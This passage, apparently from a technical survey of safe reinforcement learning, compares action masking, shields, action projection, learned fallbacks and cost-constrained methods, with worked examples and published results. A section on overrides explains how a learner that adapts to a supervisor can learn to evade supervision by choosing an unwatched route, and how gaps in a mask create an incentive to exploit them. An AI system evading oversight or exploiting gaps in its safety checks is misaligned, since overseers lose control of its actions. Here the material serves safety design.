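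Unmasked agents recovered once they had reached ladders often enough to relearn when "descend" was useful. After a billion steps on Craftax, the strongest of three network designs had a return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. The weakest had 26.9 and 30.4. On Craftax-Classic, a smaller version with 17 actions, the differences were slight, and in one case the unmasked agent did better. The suppression therefore mainly delays learning, which can badly hurt results when training is short. Huang and Ontañón's agents trained for 500,000 steps, one two-thousandth of the Craftax total, which is too few to distinguish such a delay from a failure to learn.

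### Taking the mask away

The gradient for a disallowed action's logit is zero, so the network's behavior without the mask depends on what it happened to learn from the allowed actions.

In μRTS, agents trained with a mask seem to have learned a fair amount about which actions were valid. Their returns were between 17 and 34 without the mask, compared with 40 with it. On all but the smallest map, this was far better than any agent trained with a penalty. They also gave many invalid orders. On the 24 by 24 map, about 150 of the 200 orders in each game went to invalid squares, but about 49, or roughly a quarter, went to a unit that the agent could command. Random picking would get about one in 300 right. This is probably because training raised the logit of the worker's square whenever choosing it led to a reward, so that logit was still high relative to the others after the mask was removed.

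The masked agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained did much worse when the mask was removed. On Craftax, their return had ranged from 30.4 to 45.6, depending on the network, and it fell to −0.9 for every network. In Corridor-5, where the maximum return is about 1, it fell to between 0.1 and 0.3.

It isn't clear what mask, if any, those agents acted under. Their low scores appear in a column for predicted masks, but they had no predictor. The main text describes the true masks as removed, while an appendix attributes the collapse to the missing predictor. Agents trained without a mask also had no predictor, and their scores are identical in the columns for true and predicted masks, so they evidently ran unmasked in both. This suggests that the masked agents also ran with no mask. Alternatively, the program may have taken a mask from an untrained predictor. Such a mask would block useful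 actions arbitrarily, so the score would be very weak evidence of what the policy had learned.

The score of −0.9 gives some reason for caution. Craftax awards at least 1 for each achievement and subtracts 0.1 for each health point lost, so this score corresponds to losing nine health points with no achievements. The spread over the four runs was 0.0. Random choice would select a valid action at 12 to 19 per cent of steps. An agent that achieves nothing in any run may be stuck on useless actions almost all the time, or something else may have gone wrong in the evaluation.

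If the agents did run unmasked, several differences between the games could explain the contrast with μRTS:

- The μRTS mask covered two components of each order, so the agents had learned the other six by trial and error and kept that knowledge. The Craftax mask applied to the whole list of actions.
- An invalid order in μRTS wastes one of 200 steps, and the opponent's units stand still. In Craftax the clock runs on while monsters attack.
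- The Craftax mask also blocked steps into lava, and Zabounidis and colleagues don't report how many of the unmasked episodes ended there.

In states where "descend" was invalid, the masked agent's network gave it a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 before the mask was applied. This result, reported in the appendix, is the most useful measurement for safety. An untrained network gives the action a probability of 0.023, so masked training had made the network 13 to 21 times as likely to choose it.

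The two-feature example shows how this can happen. When "descend" pays off on a ladder, the update raises the weights on both features equally. If the logit rises by 4 on the ladder, it rises by 2 in the corridor, which multiplies the action's unmasked softmax weight there by about 7. Without a mask, wasted steps in the corridor would push the logit back down, but masking removes those corrections.

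The same thing can happen to the warehouse robot. Going east leads to reward in most of the building, so training raises its logit, and the shared features also raise it somewhat at the edge of the walkway. The mask stops the robot from going east there, but no update lowers the logit. If the mask fails, the robot may well head straight for the people rather than act cautiously or choose evenly among directions. A masked policy may not have learned to avoid the actions the mask excluded, and a perfect record under the mask is not evidence that it has.

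In μRTS, training with the mask had the opposite effect and made invalid choices much rarer than chance after the mask was removed. The direction of the effect depends on how the rewards for allowed actions carry over to other states, so a designer can't assume that masking will make invalid choices rarer.

Sayegh and colleagues looked for the same effect in which inputs their agents relied on. They used SHAP, a method that divides responsibility for a decision among the inputs, and added up the share for inputs that determine whether an assignment is feasible, such as each server's free capacity. The share was 0.60 for the penalised agents and 0.52 for the masked ones, with margins that just overlap. The difference is modest, and the share is only an indirect measure of what a policy has learned. However, the penalised agents also lost less performance when the researchers raised demand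 or cut server capacity beyond anything in training. The masked agents had earned higher rewards under normal conditions, so comparing rewards alone would have favoured them.

### Predicting the mask

Sometimes a true mask is available in training but not afterwards. A simulator can look up whether a door is locked, for example, while a physical robot has only its camera. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore train a validity predictor alongside the policy. The predictor adds one output per action to the network, and each output estimates the probability $\hat\nu(s,a)$ that the action is valid. The true mask supplies the correct answers during training, and the total loss is

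$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda L_{\text{cls}}$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ measures the predictor's errors and the main experiments use $\lambda=10$. When the true mask is no longer available, the system allows every action with a predicted probability above 0.5.

Training the predictor also changes the policy's features, because the two share most of the network. To predict whether "descend" is valid, the network has to distinguish ladders from corridors, which masked training alone does not encourage. The researchers compared the network's internal activity in states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid. The correlation was about 0.8 or higher with the mask alone and about 0.4 with the predictor. In a separate run on "descend" in the appendix, the predictor lowered the correlation only to between 0.65 and 0.7.

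Most actions are invalid most of the time, and the predictor could score well by concentrating on the easy cases. One remedy, focal loss, gives less weight to answers that are already nearly right. The researchers' own version also weights each action by how much an error would change the policy:

$$w_a(s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\big|\log\pi_{\text{true}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{pred}}(a\mid s)\big|$$

Here $\pi_{\text{true}}$ and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ are the policies under the true and the predicted mask. Both use a logit bias of −20 instead of minus infinity for disallowed actions, which keeps the logarithms finite. If the predictor wrongly allows an action with a probability of 0.4 under the unmasked policy, the weight is about $0.4\times20=8$. For an action with a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.02.

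The returns on Craftax with this weighting were:

| Network | Trained without a mask | Trained with a mask | Mask and predictor, true mask in use | Mask and predictor, predicted mask in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The preprint reports a 2 per cent drop in return without the true mask. That figure compares the hybrid agent's return with predicted masks (43.2) to the return of an agent trained without any mask (43.9). With true masks, the hybrid agent scored 48.8, so its return fell by about 11 per cent without them. The drop was smaller for the other two networks. With plain focal loss, the hybrid agent's return fell much further, from 45.0 to 21.2.

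According to the published abstract, the predictor also improves performance while the true mask is still in use. The preprint's Craftax results support this for the hybrid network, whose return rose from 45.6 to 48.8. The recurrent network's return barely changed, and the feed-forward network's average return fell, though its runs varied widely.

A further experiment in the appendix trained agents with the predictor but without the mask. Under predicted masks, they did as well as agents trained with both, so training under the true mask did not produce a better predictor. If a system will have to run on predicted masks, the main benefit of masked training is faster early learning.

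The predictor was right about 99 per cent of the time, but always answering "invalid" would be right 81 to 88 per cent of the time, because only five to eight of the 43 actions are valid. At 99 per cent accuracy, each mask contains 0.43 wrong entries on average. In Craftax, most of these errors waste a step or briefly hide a useful action, but around people, one wrongly allowed action can injure someone.

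Two of the paper's choices would have to change for that purpose. The weighting ignores harm, so a dangerous action that the policy currently dislikes counts for almost nothing, even though further training may make the policy like it. A safety predictor should give such errors a weight that reflects the damage they could do. The threshold of 0.5 treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If wrongly allowing an action costs $C_h$ and wrongly blocking it costs $C_b$, the system should allow the action only if

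$$\hat\nu(s,a)>\frac{C_h}{C_h+C_b}$$

When the first error is 1,000 times as bad as the second, the threshold is about 0.999. At that level the predictor will block many safe actions, and the system will need its fallback action more often. The predicted probabilities also have to be accurate close to 1, which is hard to achieve for rare situations. An agent that seldom comes near lava gives its predictor few examples to learn from.

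## Masking compared with shields and projection

A mask acts before the policy chooses an action. A safety check can also run after the choice and replace a disallowed action with an allowed one. A shield is a component that does either of these while the system is running.

### Two places for a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. Their preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions at every step, which makes it an action mask. Their post-posed shield lets the learner pick any action, then passes it on if it is safe and replaces it with a safe one if it is not.

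For both designs, a program translates the safety rule and a simplified model of the environment each into an automaton, then combines the two into a game between the controller and the environment. It finds the states in which the controller can always follow the rule, as the deletion algorithm does. The preemptive shield outputs every action that is certain to keep the game in those states. The post-posed shield outputs the learner's action if it is one of these, and otherwise a fixed choice among them.

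One of the paper's examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second would take the tank from 94 litres to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since 3 litres could drain in the three seconds after closing.

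Because the valve rule depends on when the valve last switched, Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner is given the shield's internal state as well as the environment's. The shield and environment together form an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the shield in place. A post-posed shield must choose replacement actions with fixed probabilities, because changing them would change the environment from the learner's perspective.

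If the environment does something the model rules out, such as a leak that drains the tank faster than 1 litre per second, the shield allows every action from then on. The controller only has to succeed in environments that fit the model, so the game counts as won. In the tank example, the researchers merge all such cases into a single "paradise" state, in which every action is winning. A program that uses this construction should treat entry into that state as an alarm and switch to the fallback action.

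### The shielding experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of problem. In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs, and the robot could stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row. The other had a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only the unshielded robots broke the rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the grid with bombs, an unshielded robot that was penalized heavily for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward.

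Part of that speed came from extra updates. The learner could submit up to three actions in order of preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one. The learner updated its Q-values for any rejected actions as well as for the one carried out, so a single step could produce four updates. In the grid with the opponent, only the robot that submitted three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path, while the others settled on a longer one.

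In the second test, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without a diver while it had enough oxygen. The score was the same with and without the shield. In the water tank, all learners reached the best policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner.

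These tests support the claim that a shield doesn't have to slow learning. They are weaker evidence about safety in real deployments, because the shields had good information. The grid-world models were exact, and the Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen from the simulator, while the learner received only the screen image.

### The same check, different choices

If a mask and a post-posed shield use the same check $\varphi(s,a)$, neither ever executes an action that the check rejects, so the guarantee from the closed safe set applies to both. The resulting policies can still choose very differently among the safe actions.

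Take a policy that gives an unsafe action a probability of 0.6 and two safe actions 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.6 has to go somewhere:

| Method | First safe action | Second safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Fallback fixed to the first safe action | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Fallback fixed to the second safe action | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The mask keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between the safe actions. Random replacement splits the unsafe action's 0.6 equally between them, so the more the policy prefers the unsafe action, the closer the result gets to uniform. If the unsafe action has probability 0.98 and the safe actions have 0.015 and 0.005, the mask still gives 0.75 and 0.25, but random replacement gives 0.505 and 0.495. Redrawing from the same policy until the action is safe has the same effect as a mask, but takes 50 draws on average when the unsafe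 action has probability 0.98.

Masking also takes more computation than replacement with a ready fallback. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a mask has to check every action on the list, while replacement needs only one check. If a reachable-set check takes 5 milliseconds, a mask over 40 actions takes 200 milliseconds per decision. A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy whose logits can't be accessed, because it needs only the chosen action.

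### Which action and reward to train on

When a shield replaces an action, the training update can use either the proposed action or the one carried out. With a mask, these are the same action.

Suppose the first safe action in the example has a return of 1 and the second a return of 0. If the program trains on the proposed action, the policy gradient treats the shield as part of the environment. Under random replacement, proposing the unsafe action then has an expected return of 0.5. The gradient for each logit is the action's probability times its advantage, where the advantage is its expected return minus the average over all proposals:

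| Method | Unsafe action | First safe action | Second safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | +0.19 | −0.19 |
| Random replacement | −0.06 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Fallback fixed to the first safe action | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

Random replacement lowers the unsafe action's logit, which a replacement mask never does directly, but only because proposing the unsafe action leads to a mediocre return. If the fallback is the best action, proposing the unsafe action gives the same return as proposing the best one, and training raises the unsafe action's logit. The shield still prevents harm, but the policy would be more dangerous if the shield were removed. Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy in this way, so the shield has to stay on after training.

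The usual remedy is to penalize the policy each time the shield replaces its proposed action. A penalty of 0.5 in the last row changes the gradient for the unsafe logit from +0.06 to −0.06. Unlike the penalties in μRTS, this one trains the policy on unsafe actions without the system taking any, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop proposing them.

Training on the action carried out is correct for ordinary Q-learning, whose update doesn't depend on who chose the action. It is wrong for an ordinary policy gradient. If every safe action has the same return $G$, the true gradient is zero, but under random replacement the average update is

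$$G\,\big([0,\,0.6,\,0.4]-[0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1]\big)=G\,[-0.6,\,0.3,\,0.3]$$

This is the error of naive masking again, with the distribution of executed actions in place of the masked policy. (Krasowski and colleagues use the word "naive" for training on the proposed action, which has nothing to do with naive masking.)

### When the actions are continuous

A robot that can set its speed to any value between 0 and 2 metres per second has no list of logits. Its network usually outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the program draws a speed from that distribution. Suppose the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a person ahead limits the safe speed to 0.6.

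The closest counterpart of the masked softmax is to cut the distribution off at the limits and rescale the rest:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\int_{A(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)\,da'}\qquad\text{for } a \text{ in the allowed set } A(s)$$

About a fifth of the probability lies between 0 and 0.6 here, so each allowed speed becomes about five times as likely. The integral is easy in one dimension, but it usually has no formula when there are several dimensions and the allowed set is irregular. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) list Stolz and colleagues (2024) as an example of sampling from within the safe set. They note that such methods rely on the set having a convenient structure, because the program often has to compute the set's centre or boundary efficiently.

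Krasowski and colleagues use a simpler method and shrink the whole range of actions to fit the allowed one. In each dimension,

$$\tilde a=(a-a_{\min})\,\frac{\tilde a_{\max}-\tilde a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}+\tilde a_{\min}$$

where the limits with a tilde belong to the allowed range. A proposed speed of 2 becomes 0.6, and a speed of 1 becomes 0.3. Safe proposals change too, and 0.4 becomes 0.12. Rescaling therefore gives the same network output a different meaning in each state.

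The method requires the full range and the allowed range to be boxes with the same centre, although the formula would work without a common centre. This requirement excludes the example, because no interval centred on 1 fits between 0 and 0.6. A second dimension makes the requirement more restrictive. Suppose a robot sets two motors between −1 and 1, and an action is safe if the two values add up to at most 0.5. The largest safe box centred on zero covers under 9 per cent of the safe actions, while one that can lie anywhere covers 54 per cent.

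Action projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one:

$$\tilde a=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1$$

Projection leaves safe proposals unchanged and lowers any speed above 0.6 to 0.6. In the example, it lowers the speed 79 per cent of the time, so the robot mostly drives at the limit. Projection suits continuous controls such as motors and steering better than discrete choices such as "deliver, recharge, wait", which have no natural distance between them.

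Designers often derive the constraint from a control barrier function $h(s)$, a measure of how far the system is from danger that must never become negative. Let $h$ be the distance to the person, and require that it shrink no faster than a fixed share of itself per second. A robot heading straight for the person at speed $v$ then has to satisfy

$$v\le\alpha h$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ per second, the limit is 0.6 metres per second at a distance of 1.2 metres, and it falls to zero as the distance does. Finding such a function is hard when the obstacles move. The other common method searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a safe terminal set, carries out the first action, and keeps the previous plan as a fallback.

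### A benchmark on two control tasks

The most direct comparison comes from Krasowski and colleagues, who tested masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks. One was balancing an inverted pendulum, and the other was keeping a quadrotor hovering at a fixed point. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All methods used the same closed safe set.

The researchers trained each configuration ten times with each of five algorithms. DQN (a deep version of Q-learning) and PPO chose from a list of actions, while a continuous version of PPO, TD3 and SAC set continuous values. For the main comparison, the researchers trained all agents on the actions the agents proposed.

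No agent using any of the three safeguards broke the safety rule. The proof guarantees this when disturbances stay within the assumed bounds, as they did in the simulation, so the result mainly shows that the code was correct. Without a safeguard, the three continuous agents had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent when tested on the quadrotor.

Replacement with a random safe action earned the highest reward on average over the five algorithms. The paper also reports that replacement intervened least, but the comparison with masking is hard to interpret because intervention is measured differently for the two methods. For replacement, it is the share of steps in which the action was changed, while for masking, it compares the size of the allowed set with its size at the hovering point.

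The average hides large differences between algorithms. The appendix gives the following rewards for trained agents on the quadrotor, where values closer to zero are better:

| Algorithm | Kind of action | Mask | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | list | about −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |
| DQN | list | −0.15 | about −0.05 | about −0.09 |
| PPO | continuous | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
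| TD3 | continuous | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |

The boxes can explain at most part of masking's weak average. They may lower it because the continuous mask can exclude most of the safe actions. But masking also did worse than random replacement with both PPO and DQN when they used an action list, which involves no box. With TD3, which did use the box, masking gave the best result of all. The box may have hurt continuous PPO, but the benchmark has no continuous mask without a box to compare it with.

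Exploration may be another reason, since random replacement makes the agent try safe actions that its policy would rarely choose, while a mask keeps the policy's preferences. But the evidence for any ranking on lists is weak. The standard deviations for PPO with a mask and with random replacement were 0.14 and 0.16, larger than the gap between the two results, and DQN's result with a mask varied just as much.

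The choice of replacement action mattered as much as the choice of method. When PPO chose from a list of actions, replacement with a fixed failsafe controller scored −0.34, far below random replacement. With continuous PPO, the controller did better, scoring −0.27 against −0.39 for random replacement. Other studies in the survey also have conflicting results. Ceusters and colleagues found that a failsafe action worked better than a random one in energy management, and Brosowsky and colleagues found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection in adaptive cruise control. The average in this benchmark is therefore not a good reason to give up masking when the policy chooses from a list of actions.

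The results on training data are clearer and agree with the algebra. For PPO with a list of actions and random replacement, training on the executed action lowered the quadrotor score from −0.13 to −0.42. For TD3, which learns from old experience anyway, the same change moved the score from −0.19 to −0.18. Penalizing replaced proposals gave the best average for both replacement and projection. The penalty was constant in these tests, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning.

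Projection was the most troublesome method to run. Small numerical errors sometimes made the optimisation problem unsolvable, so the system still needed a fallback. Projection also moved actions to the edge of the safe set, which tended to leave few safe actions at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the set to almost nothing. The researchers recommend projection mainly to people who already have a barrier function or a predictive controller.

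### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of adding projection, which differ in whether the learning algorithm takes it into account. The projection can be part of the environment, so that the network outputs any action and learns from the outcome. It can also be the last layer of the policy, so that the training program differentiates through it.

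Both suffer from what the researchers call action aliasing. Suppose the best speed is 0.4, the limit is 0.6 and the network proposes 1.9. The robot drives at 0.6, just as it would if the network proposed 1.8. A small change to the proposal therefore doesn't affect the outcome, and the learner gets no indication that a lower speed would be better.

The problem is most serious for a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action $a=\pi_\theta(s)$ and learns by following the slope of the Q-value. Write $\Phi$ for the projection. The two updates for one state are

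$$\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}\qquad\text{(in the environment)}$$

$$\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\,\frac{\partial \Phi(s,a)}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial Q(s,\tilde a)}{\partial \tilde a}\qquad\text{(in the policy)}$$

In the first, $Q$ has zero slope for proposals above 0.6 because they all have the same outcome. In the second, $Q$ has a useful slope at 0.6, but it is multiplied by the projection's derivative, which is zero. With several action dimensions, the update loses only its component perpendicular to the boundary. The robot can still learn to steer while its speed is stuck, except at a corner of the safe set, where more of the update is lost.

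Projection in the environment has an accidental advantage over differentiating through the projection. A neural network learns $Q$ from data and rarely gets it perfectly flat, so the remaining slope may let the policy escape. When the program differentiates through the projection, it computes a derivative of exactly zero every time.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions make identical updates throughout training if the policy is stochastic and the critic estimates only state values. Their theory doesn't cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient.

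A penalty helps here too. If the penalty is the squared distance $w(a-\tilde a)^2$, a proposal of 1.9 that is projected to 0.6 has a penalty of $1.69w$. The penalty's slope of $2.6w$ pulls the proposal down to 0.6, where the ordinary update can take over. When the projection is in the environment, the designer subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the critic also gives lower values to states that lead to later corrections, and the policy learns to avoid them. When the projection is in the policy, a penalty in the reward doesn't remove the zero derivative. Earlier work added the distance to the policy's training loss instead, which pulls the proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues add a second critic that estimates future penalties.

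In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was in the policy than when it was in the environment. With suitable remedies, projection in the policy matched or outperformed projection in the environment across a range of tasks. But it also needs a differentiable projection and more computation, so projection in the environment with a distance penalty is the sensible starting point.

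### Learning the fallback

Most of these methods need a safe action worked out beforehand, but recovery-based shielding learns one. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train two policies together. The task policy is trained to earn reward, and the backup policy is trained to minimise the probability of ever breaking the safety rule. The shield uses the task policy's action if the risk is low enough, and the backup policy's action otherwise.

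The risk of an action is the probability of breaking the rule if the system takes that action once and then follows the backup policy. The shield compares this risk with a threshold $\epsilon_t$ for step $t$. A poor backup makes many actions look risky, so the shield allows more actions as the backup improves. An earlier method, Recovery RL, measured risk for the task policy and the backup together. According to Goodall and Belardinelli, this can block actions that a good backup would make safe.

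The thresholds must sum to at most a total budget $\epsilon$. This limits accumulated risk, which a constant threshold does not: a vehicle could take a 2 per cent risk a hundred times a day. A budget of 5 per cent spread evenly over 1,000 steps leaves 0.005 per cent for each step. The researchers say an even split is typically too conservative. They also describe a version that deducts only the immediate risk of each step and carries over the rest of the budget.

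The paper's theorem states that the probability of a violation stays within $\epsilon$ if the thresholds add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup's own risk at the start is below $\epsilon$. These conditions aren't quite enough. Suppose the budget is 10 per cent and every action at the start has a 9 per cent risk of an immediate accident. With a threshold of 1 per cent for the first step, the shield hands control to the backup, which runs the 9 per cent risk anyway. With a threshold of 9 per cent for the second step, the shield then allows an avoidable risk of 8.9 per cent. The total is

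$$0.09+0.91\times0.089\approx0.17$$

The guarantee holds if the backup's risk at the start counts towards the budget as well.

How much a user can rely on the shield during training depends on what the system knows. If it knows all the transition probabilities, it can compute the risks exactly and the limit applies from the first step. If it estimates the probabilities by counting, the guarantee requires a number of visits to each state-action pair on the order of

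$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\,|S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must show, $\epsilon'$ is a margin smaller than the step threshold, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 and a margin of 1 per cent, the expression comes to 100 million visits before the logarithm. Some of those visits are to the dangerous actions. In the third version, the system learns the risks directly by trial and error, and the guarantee applies only once learning has converged. Neither of the last two would protect people around a robot that starts from nothing.

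The training update for a rejected action sets its value to zero. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that rewards are never negative, so zero is the lowest possible value and the task policy learns to avoid the action. This has the same effect as masking the target in Q-learning. If the robot loses a point for every step, however, the policy learns to prefer the rejected action, because zero is higher than the value of any real route. A designer who uses negative rewards has to set the value below every possible return or mask the target.

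In tests on small simulated problems with ten runs each, the learned shields met the required safety level in almost all cases, and failed mainly on the larger problems. The version with known probabilities got higher returns than ProbShield, another method with a formal guarantee, on all four problems used to compare them. On one of these, a media-streaming task, its safety rate was 95.1 per cent against a requirement of 96 per cent, a shortfall within the sampling error. The proof of convergence doesn't cover that task as reported, because its returns were negative.

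### Learners that ignore an override and learners that adapt

An override also affects what the agent learns to do before it reaches the place where the override happens. Langlois and Everitt's *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) examines this effect. The warehouse robot example shows how the effect depends on the learning rule.

As in the Q-learning example, a delivery from the walkway's entrance is worth 0.59 by the walkway and 0.35 by the detour, and one step earlier the robot can choose another aisle worth 0.43. At the entrance the robot always tries the walkway, but a supervisor sends it on the detour four times out of five. Going to the entrance is therefore really worth

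$$0.9\times(0.2\times0.59+0.8\times0.35)=0.36$$

and the other aisle is the better choice. Whether the robot finds this out depends on the update:

| Learning rule | Value it learns for going to the entrance | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the executed action | 0.53 | entrance |
| Q-learning on the proposed action | 0.36 | other aisle |
| SARSA with the executed next action | 0.36 | other aisle |
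| SARSA with the proposed next action | 0.53 | entrance |
| Policy gradient on the proposed action | 0.36 | other aisle |

Q-learning on executed actions does not account for the override. It updates the walkway's value only when the robot gets through, so that value stays at 0.59, and the target uses the highest value among the next actions. If the program records the proposed action instead, the updates include the failures too, and the value falls to 0.40. SARSA is a variant of Q-learning whose target uses the next action on record instead of the best one. In both SARSA rows the program updates the values of executed actions, so the result depends on which next action goes into the target. A policy gradient learns from the returns the robot receives.

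A learner that adapts to the override can learn to avoid the supervisor, although adapting seems the better behaviour when avoidance is impossible. Suppose the walkway has a second, unwatched entrance that makes the delivery one step longer and has a value of 0.48. A learner that ignores the override still prefers the watched entrance, which it values at 0.53. A learner that adapts compares 0.48 with 0.36 and 0.43, and chooses the unwatched entrance. It learns to evade supervision because being stopped delays the delivery, even though no part of the reward refers to supervision.

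A mask removes the difference between the learning rules if the program also applies the mask in the update. The robot can't propose the walkway at a masked entrance, so under every rule in the table it adapts and learns 0.31, the masked value in the Q-learning example.

The incentive to find a gap therefore remains. If the mask covers the first entrance but misses the second, all of these learners will prefer the second, at 0.48. A designer can remove the incentive by including the harm in the reward, or close the gap by making the check cover every way onto the walkway.

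## Masking compared with limits on expected cost

To put harm into the reward, a designer has to say how many parcels an injury is worth. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, asks for a limit instead. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 if the robot bumps into someone and 0 otherwise. The policy should earn as much as possible while its expected total cost $J_C$ stays within a budget $d$:

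$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Suppose each episode is one delivery, a trip along the walkway ends in a bump 5 per cent of the time, and the detour never causes one. With a limit of 0.01 expected bumps per episode, the best policy takes the walkway as often as the limit allows, because the walkway has the higher return. That is 20 per cent of trips, since $0.2\times0.05=0.01$. The policy's expected return is $0.2\times0.59+0.8\times0.35=0.40$, compared with 0.35 for a robot whose mask always blocks the walkway.

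### One Lagrangian update

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price on cost, the multiplier $\lambda$, which rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out one update as follows:

1. Run the current policy, record rewards and costs, and compute the average cost per episode, $\hat J_C$.
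2. Change the price to $\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+K(\hat J_C-d))$, where $K$ sets how fast it moves.
3. Update two critics, one for reward and one for cost. A single critic for both would be out of date whenever the price changed.
4. Move the policy's weights in the direction $\dfrac{\nabla J-\lambda\nabla J_C}{1+\lambda}$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops a high price from making the step too large.

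Suppose the penalty per bump starts at 0, with $K=10$, and the robot takes the walkway on 80 per cent of trips. In 1,000 episodes it bumps into someone about 40 times, so $\hat J_C=0.04$ and the penalty rises to 0.3. The walkway is now worth $0.59-0.3\times0.05=0.575$, still far more than the detour's 0.35, so the update makes the robot more likely to use the walkway. The two routes are worth the same only when the penalty reaches $0.24/0.05=4.8$. If the robot stayed at 80 per cent, that would take 16 updates and 640 bumps, while the budget allows 160 over the same episodes.

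The Lagrange multiplier doesn't settle at 4.8 either. It climbs while the cost is over budget, the robot switches to the detour, and the multiplier then drifts down until the walkway scores better again. Stooke and colleagues saw such overshoots or oscillations in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. They added two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current excess and one that responds when the cost is rising, and the swings became much smaller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that this improved version still oscillates and often breaks the limit. Their own method reduces violations by up to 74 per cent, so about a quarter remain even in the best case.

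Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, checks the budget before each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update as

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C+b^\top\Delta\theta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta\le\delta$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and the last condition limits how far the policy moves, measured by KL divergence. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) concludes that CPO keeps training safe apart from a small error term. The tests in *SteinGate* (2026) don't bear this out, since CPO's costs stayed close to or above the limit during training. The error term is small only if the gradients are accurate, and in practice they come from a limited batch of episodes.

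### What each guarantee permits

A budget of 0.01 harmful events per episode permits 10,000 in a million episodes, and the true number can be higher while the penalty is still adjusting. A correct, closed mask permits none, during training or afterwards, but its check must be right in every state the system can reach. If episodes last 100 steps and the policy takes a wrongly allowed, harmful action once in 10,000 steps, a million episodes will also contain 10,000 harmful events. The mask has no way to reduce that number, whereas training under a cost budget responds to the harm it records.

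The budget may also permit more than it seems to, because many formulations discount future costs as they do rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, an injury at step 500 counts as 0.0066 of an injury, so a robot that injured someone at that step in every episode would stay within a budget of 0.01. Stooke and colleagues avoided this by adding up undiscounted costs over whole episodes, which is the only sensible choice for physical harm.

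A policy can also have a low average cost and still have some episodes with very high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports costs for a simulated car that drives to a goal past hazards. A Lagrangian method had a mean cost of 16.65, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. Another method, designed to limit the worst outcomes, had a mean cost of 1.02 and no cost in at least nine episodes out of ten, but about one episode in a hundred had a cost of 39 or more.

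Very small budgets are hard to learn from because safety feedback becomes sparse as violations become rare, as Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) point out in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. At one injury per 10,000 episodes, 90 per cent of 1,000-episode batches contain no injuries, and the learner can't tell from those batches which actions are dangerous. To address this, they use a critic that estimates how near the policy is to a future violation. The exact value is zero only in states from which the policy is certain to stay safe, so these states form a closed safe set for that one policy, but the learned critic only approximates this value. In an emergency-braking test, their policy stayed safe from every state they evaluated and came within 1.05 per cent of the optimum on average.

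### Setting the budget to zero

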